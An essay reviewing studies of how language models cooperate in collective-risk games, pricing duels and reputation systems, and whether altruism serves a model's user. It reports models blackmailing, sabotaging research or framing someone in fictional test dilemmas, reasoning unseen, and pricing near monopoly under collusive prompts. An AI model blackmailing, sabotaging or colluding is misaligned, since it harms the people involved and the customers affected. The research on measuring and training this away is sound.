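Language models sometimes cooperate in ways that no altruism weight can explain. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a collective-risk game with six players. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool in each of ten rounds. Players get nothing back from the pool, but if it ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

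When six copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share (20 units per player) at every positive risk they faced, the lowest of which was 10%.

At that risk, a player will contribute 20 only with a very high weight on the others' payoffs. If the other five players each contribute 20, a player who does the same keeps 20, while one who contributes nothing keeps 40 with probability 0.9, or 36 on average. Contributing therefore costs the player 16 on average. It raises each of the others' expected payoffs from 18 to 20, a total gain of 10, so contributing is worthwhile only if $a$ is at least 1.6.

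The same calculation for any risk gives the condition

$$p \geq \frac{1}{2+5a}$$

With five such partners, a selfish player contributes if the risk is at least 50%, and a full altruist contributes if it is at least 14%. But at any risk below 50%, the group does better if nobody contributes. Between 14% and 50%, full altruists can therefore get stuck paying for protection that costs more than it's worth, much as altruistic students can get stuck not studying.

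At zero risk, contributions protect nobody, so even an extreme altruist would keep its money. Four of the five models contributed anyway.

The pattern persisted under neutral wording, though the original prompt may have been partly responsible, since it told players that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. When the prompt stated that only the player's own final payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk. Several models correctly identified the better-paying option at different risks, yet hardly changed their contributions.

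Models that reason at length may behave differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models become free riders in public goods games.

### Training a chosen disposition

Lu and colleagues tried to train GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to follow an explicit objective. They worked out the best choices in three kinds of two-player game for a selfish agent and for one of Alger and Weibull's moral agents with a moral weight of $1/2$, then fine-tuned versions of the model on these choices and the reasoning behind them. The original model often cooperated regardless of the payoffs, while the fine-tuned versions followed their objectives more closely.

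The agents then set prices in a market with two firms, a task outside their training. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish agent charged the price that selfish firms charge in equilibrium, and the moral agent charged significantly less. The moral objective implies that it should have charged more, because a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should set a price above the equilibrium, as altruistic firms do in the quadratic game. The moral agent may have learned to associate morality with fair dealing, including towards customers, without learning the formula.

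Experiments at Anthropic also show that results depend heavily on the training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

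Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, and took about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better in a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

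Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but it doesn't always. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI it was playing wasn't called Claude. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

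A misconduct rate doesn't measure a model's altruism weight, and a model that never blackmails anyone might still bargain hard. But these results give little reason to assume that a model trained to be considerate in conversation will care equally about the other side in a negotiation.

### Whether partners would reward an altruistic model

An altruist gains from a partner's response only if the partner can tell that it is altruistic, as the case of hidden weights showed. A developer's published principles are an imperfect guide, because they describe how a model should behave by default, and users can instruct it otherwise. In the study by Abels and colleagues, instructions alone moved $\theta$ in the games from 0.05 to 0.93, so a partner that can't see them could easily misjudge the agent.

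Tests can also mislead partners. A partner that relied on the one-off tests would have expected the uninstructed models to be full altruists, but they then played almost selfishly. An agent's written reasoning may become less informative, even where partners can read it. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

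An agent's past behaviour is probably a better guide, if other agents can find out about it. In the games of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent sees only how many players cooperated in the previous round, so it can't tell which players were generous. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) lets agents gossip in repeated games where helping another agent lowers the helper's payoff by 1. The agents mostly spoke negatively about a greedy agent, and reasoning models criticised it more strongly.

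A selfish agent can also build a good record of cooperation. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* are self-interested, and those that cooperate cite reputation and long-term payoffs. One that runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuses to help when there is no history and consequences are unlikely. A good record also doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate to the end. Huynh and colleagues found that in mixed groups where the other players contributed exactly their fair share, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round often made the group miss its target.

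Even a partner that recognises an altruist may not adjust to it. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always contributed nothing or always contributed the maximum. The group then either cannot reach its target or is certain to, so the model's contributions help nobody, but no model consistently contributed nothing. Partners this inflexible would neither reward nor exploit an altruist, so its concern for others would bring it only the direct loss.

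Training can produce more responsive partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B and paired them with each other. Some learned from their own rewards ($a=0$), some from the sum of both players' rewards ($a=1$), and some through Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions influence its partner.

In the game Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with agents trained on summed rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained only on their own rewards. An altruist can benefit from such a partner because it gets cooperation that a selfish agent doesn't. But the partner responds to what an agent does, so a selfish agent that acted like an altruist should get the same treatment.

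### The agent's payoff and its user's

When a language model acts for a user, the material payoff to that user is the result the model gets for them, such as a price or a share of a resource. The model can be trained to maximise a different score. For example, an agent trained on the sum of its own and its partner's rewards scores higher whenever the partner gains more than the agent loses, even if the agent's user ends up worse off.

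In the collective-risk game with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a model that contributes its share alongside five others lowers its user's expected payoff by 16 units. Huynh and colleagues also prove that an agent that contributes less than another in its group has a higher expected payoff, unless the group misses the target and a catastrophe is certain.

That comparison doesn't settle which model a user should choose, because different models lead to different group outcomes. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy models that earn more. In a population of six, this copying favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that met in random groups, it favoured a model that contributes exactly its fair share, at risks of 50% and 90%. As in Bester and Güth's game, an agent can earn less than its partners and still spread. But at those risks, a selfish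 player with five fair-share partners does at least as well by contributing its share as by contributing less, so this isn't evidence that altruism benefits the altruist.

A user's gain can also harm people outside the game. When prompts encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o set prices close to the monopoly level, which suits the firms' owners but not their customers. The moral agent's low prices under competitive prompts suit the customers instead of the owners.

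Users can largely get a selfish agent by asking for one, at least from the three models that Abels and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether a user would do better with an altruistic agent, because none of these experiments raises one model's concern for others and then measures how well its user does after its partners adjust.
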